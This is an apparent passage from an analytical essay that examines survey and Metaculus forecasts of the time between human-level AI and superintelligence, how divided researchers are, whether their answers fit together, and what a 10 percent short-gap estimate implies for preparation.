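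Neither group gives much probability to a takeoff of minutes or days. Most of the Metaculus probability is on a moderate takeoff. The researchers lean toward a slow one, but that depends on how many years count as "decades". If a slow takeoff must last at least twenty years, the fitted curves put the researchers' probability at 47 to 53 percent. With the same cutoff, the Metaculus probability falls much less, from 25 to about 19 percent.

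We can sort the answers to the 2012–13 poll the same way if we assume a constant yearly chance of superintelligence after human-level AI, which roughly fits them. This implies about a 56 percent chance of a gap of ten years or less for participants in the AGI conferences, and 23 percent for the most-cited authors. Enthusiasts therefore already leaned toward a moderate takeoff, while mainstream researchers leaned toward a slow one.

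### The people behind the median

A median of 10 percent could mean that nearly all researchers answered 10 percent, or that some expect an intelligence explosion while others rule one out. AI Impacts has released the individual answers, but its reports summarize the 2023 answers about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence only with medians and a chart. The reports give more figures for earlier surveys and related questions.

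In 2016, the middle half of the researchers put the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at between 1 and 25 percent. If the chance stayed the same every year, an answer of 1 percent would imply a 50 percent chance within about 138 years, and an answer of 25 percent would imply the same chance within five. At most a quarter of the researchers gave more than 25 percent, so only a small minority thought superintelligence would probably come within two years.

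The 2023 answers about HLMI suggest how widely researchers may disagree about superintelligence within 30 years. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years, while the 15th percentile answer was 10 percent and the 85th was 95 percent. If answers about superintelligence vary as much, about one researcher in seven thinks it very unlikely within 30 years and another one in seven is nearly certain of it.

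Researchers disagree even more about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who gave the full automation of labor almost no chance and another who considered it almost certain. A median that falls between these clusters is close to few researchers' answers. The forecasts for HLMI didn't split this way, and AI Impacts hasn't reported whether the forecasts for the gap do.

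For this reason Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of opinion along with any headline number. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations, the median researcher gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048, but the middle half of researchers gave it between 1 and 60 percent. Grace wrote of the 2022 survey that nearly every combination of date and probability for HLMI was more or less endorsed by at least one respondent.

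The researchers don't seem to know how divided they are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much". Researchers who haven't noticed the disagreement have had little reason to find out what the other side knows.

### Do the researchers' answers fit together?

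In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent only one of its three questions about an intelligence explosion, so the answers cannot show whether any individual would have contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the three groups should have held similar views, and their answers should be consistent with each other.

The median probability of a tenfold speedup in technology was 20 percent for two years after HLMI and 80 percent for thirty years after. For superintelligence, the medians were 10 and 60 percent. Of the 299 people who rated the explosion argument, 9 percent called it "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 20 percent "likely", 24 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 23 percent "quite unlikely".

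Although 53 percent gave the argument at least about an even chance, "about even" covers probabilities from 41 to 60 percent, so this figure doesn't show that a majority thought the argument likely to be right. The share who called it likely or quite likely was 29 percent, while the other 71 percent rated it about even or worse. Grace and colleagues had found the same 29 percent in 2016, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved more than a decade earlier between the two surveys.

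The answers for two years fit together easily, since technology could speed up before any machine was vastly better than people.

One possible explanation for the thirty-year answers is that researchers took "all professions" literally. They might expect AI to become vastly better than humans at science and engineering, which is enough for a tenfold speedup, but never at psychotherapy or bookkeeping, where there may not be room for vast improvement. If so, the 60 percent understates how likely they think superintelligence is in the fields that matter most for further progress.

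They may instead expect AI to level off. Machines a little better than people could spend decades working through problems in medicine, energy and materials while getting diminishing returns from efforts to improve their own intelligence. Technology would advance faster, but superintelligence might never arrive. This view is internally consistent, but it conflicts with the explosion argument, in which faster technological progress includes faster progress in AI.

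Neither reading works if respondents remembered that machines "vastly cheaper" than people also count as superintelligence. If the tenfold speedup applies to hardware too, costs fall twentyfold in one year instead of ten, so almost any future with the speedup would also have superintelligence within about a year. The second probability for thirty years should then be close to 80 percent, but it is 20 points lower.

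The explosion argument raises a similar problem. The median respondent gave it about even odds, and under the argument the feedback loop has less than five years to work. Yet the curves fitted to the answers on superintelligence give only an 18 to 22 percent chance that it arrives within five years of HLMI. Together, these figures imply that even after an explosion, AI would usually still fall short of superintelligence at the five-year mark. That is possible if the speedup takes most of the five years to build, or if people rated only whether the loop "could" have this effect.

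The most likely explanation is that many respondents skipped the words about cost and pictured superintelligence as much more remote than a faster economy. The surveys therefore broadly suggest that researchers think rapid acceleration is quite possible and expect superintelligence to come later, but they are weaker evidence of exactly how the two are connected.

### Two arguments from the same 10 percent

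People can use the two-year median, a 10 percent chance that the gap is under two years, to argue for calm or for alarm. The argument for calm is that this leaves a 90 percent chance of a longer gap, so AI researchers expect to have years to correct mistakes.

This is a fair description of opinion. At least half the researchers put the chance of a gap longer than two years at 90 percent or more. Two years is enough for eight rounds of building and testing at three months each. The researchers' views on safety work also fit this expectation. In 2023, 54 percent said that the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals, as described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was very important or among the most important in the field. But about 70 percent considered work on it today no more valuable than work on other problems in AI. People who expected only one or two tries might have answered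 differently, though many may have given this answer because they thought HLMI was far off.

There may still not be time for correction. The argument holds only if the 90 percent is about right, and the respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Most of them probably produced the number in seconds, and they underestimated how quickly AI would go from contest mathematics to famous open problems. The argument also depends on the whole gap being available for correction, but a system could become too dangerous to correct long before it is vastly better than people at every profession. A laboratory that planned on eight rounds because of this survey could therefore have fewer.

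The second use is to say that a 10 percent chance of a gap under two years is too high to ignore. This argument can tolerate much larger errors. Preparing is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a short gap, *L* the harm that preparation would prevent in that case, and *C* its cost. At 10 percent, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times the cost. If the researchers' figure is ten times too high, it has to be more than a hundred times the cost, which is still a low bar if the harm is a catastrophe. The Metaculus forecast of 46 percent, though it measures a different gap, would make the case stronger.

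A large enough error could still defeat the argument. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked, and they were much lower when people first saw example odds for other rare events. Perhaps some researchers write "10 percent" when they mean "I can't rule it out". Grace and colleagues think their respondents' expertise and training with numbers may protect them somewhat. The one wording effect that AI Impacts has measured repeatedly also suggests the opposite error, because researchers asked about fixed periods tend to give lower probabilities than their answers in years would imply.

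The argument also doesn't show which preparations are worthwhile. A short gap does harm only if something goes wrong in it, and *L* counts only the harm that a particular measure would prevent. A plan that takes five years to carry out after HLMI arrives would be useless if the gap were two years or less, which is the case it was meant for, while work finished beforehand would help however long the gap turned out to be. In AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey, Katja Grace suggests that the right response to such rough estimates is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. The 10 percent estimate justifies that analysis, but it is much too weak as evidence to support a schedule that depends on having more than two years.
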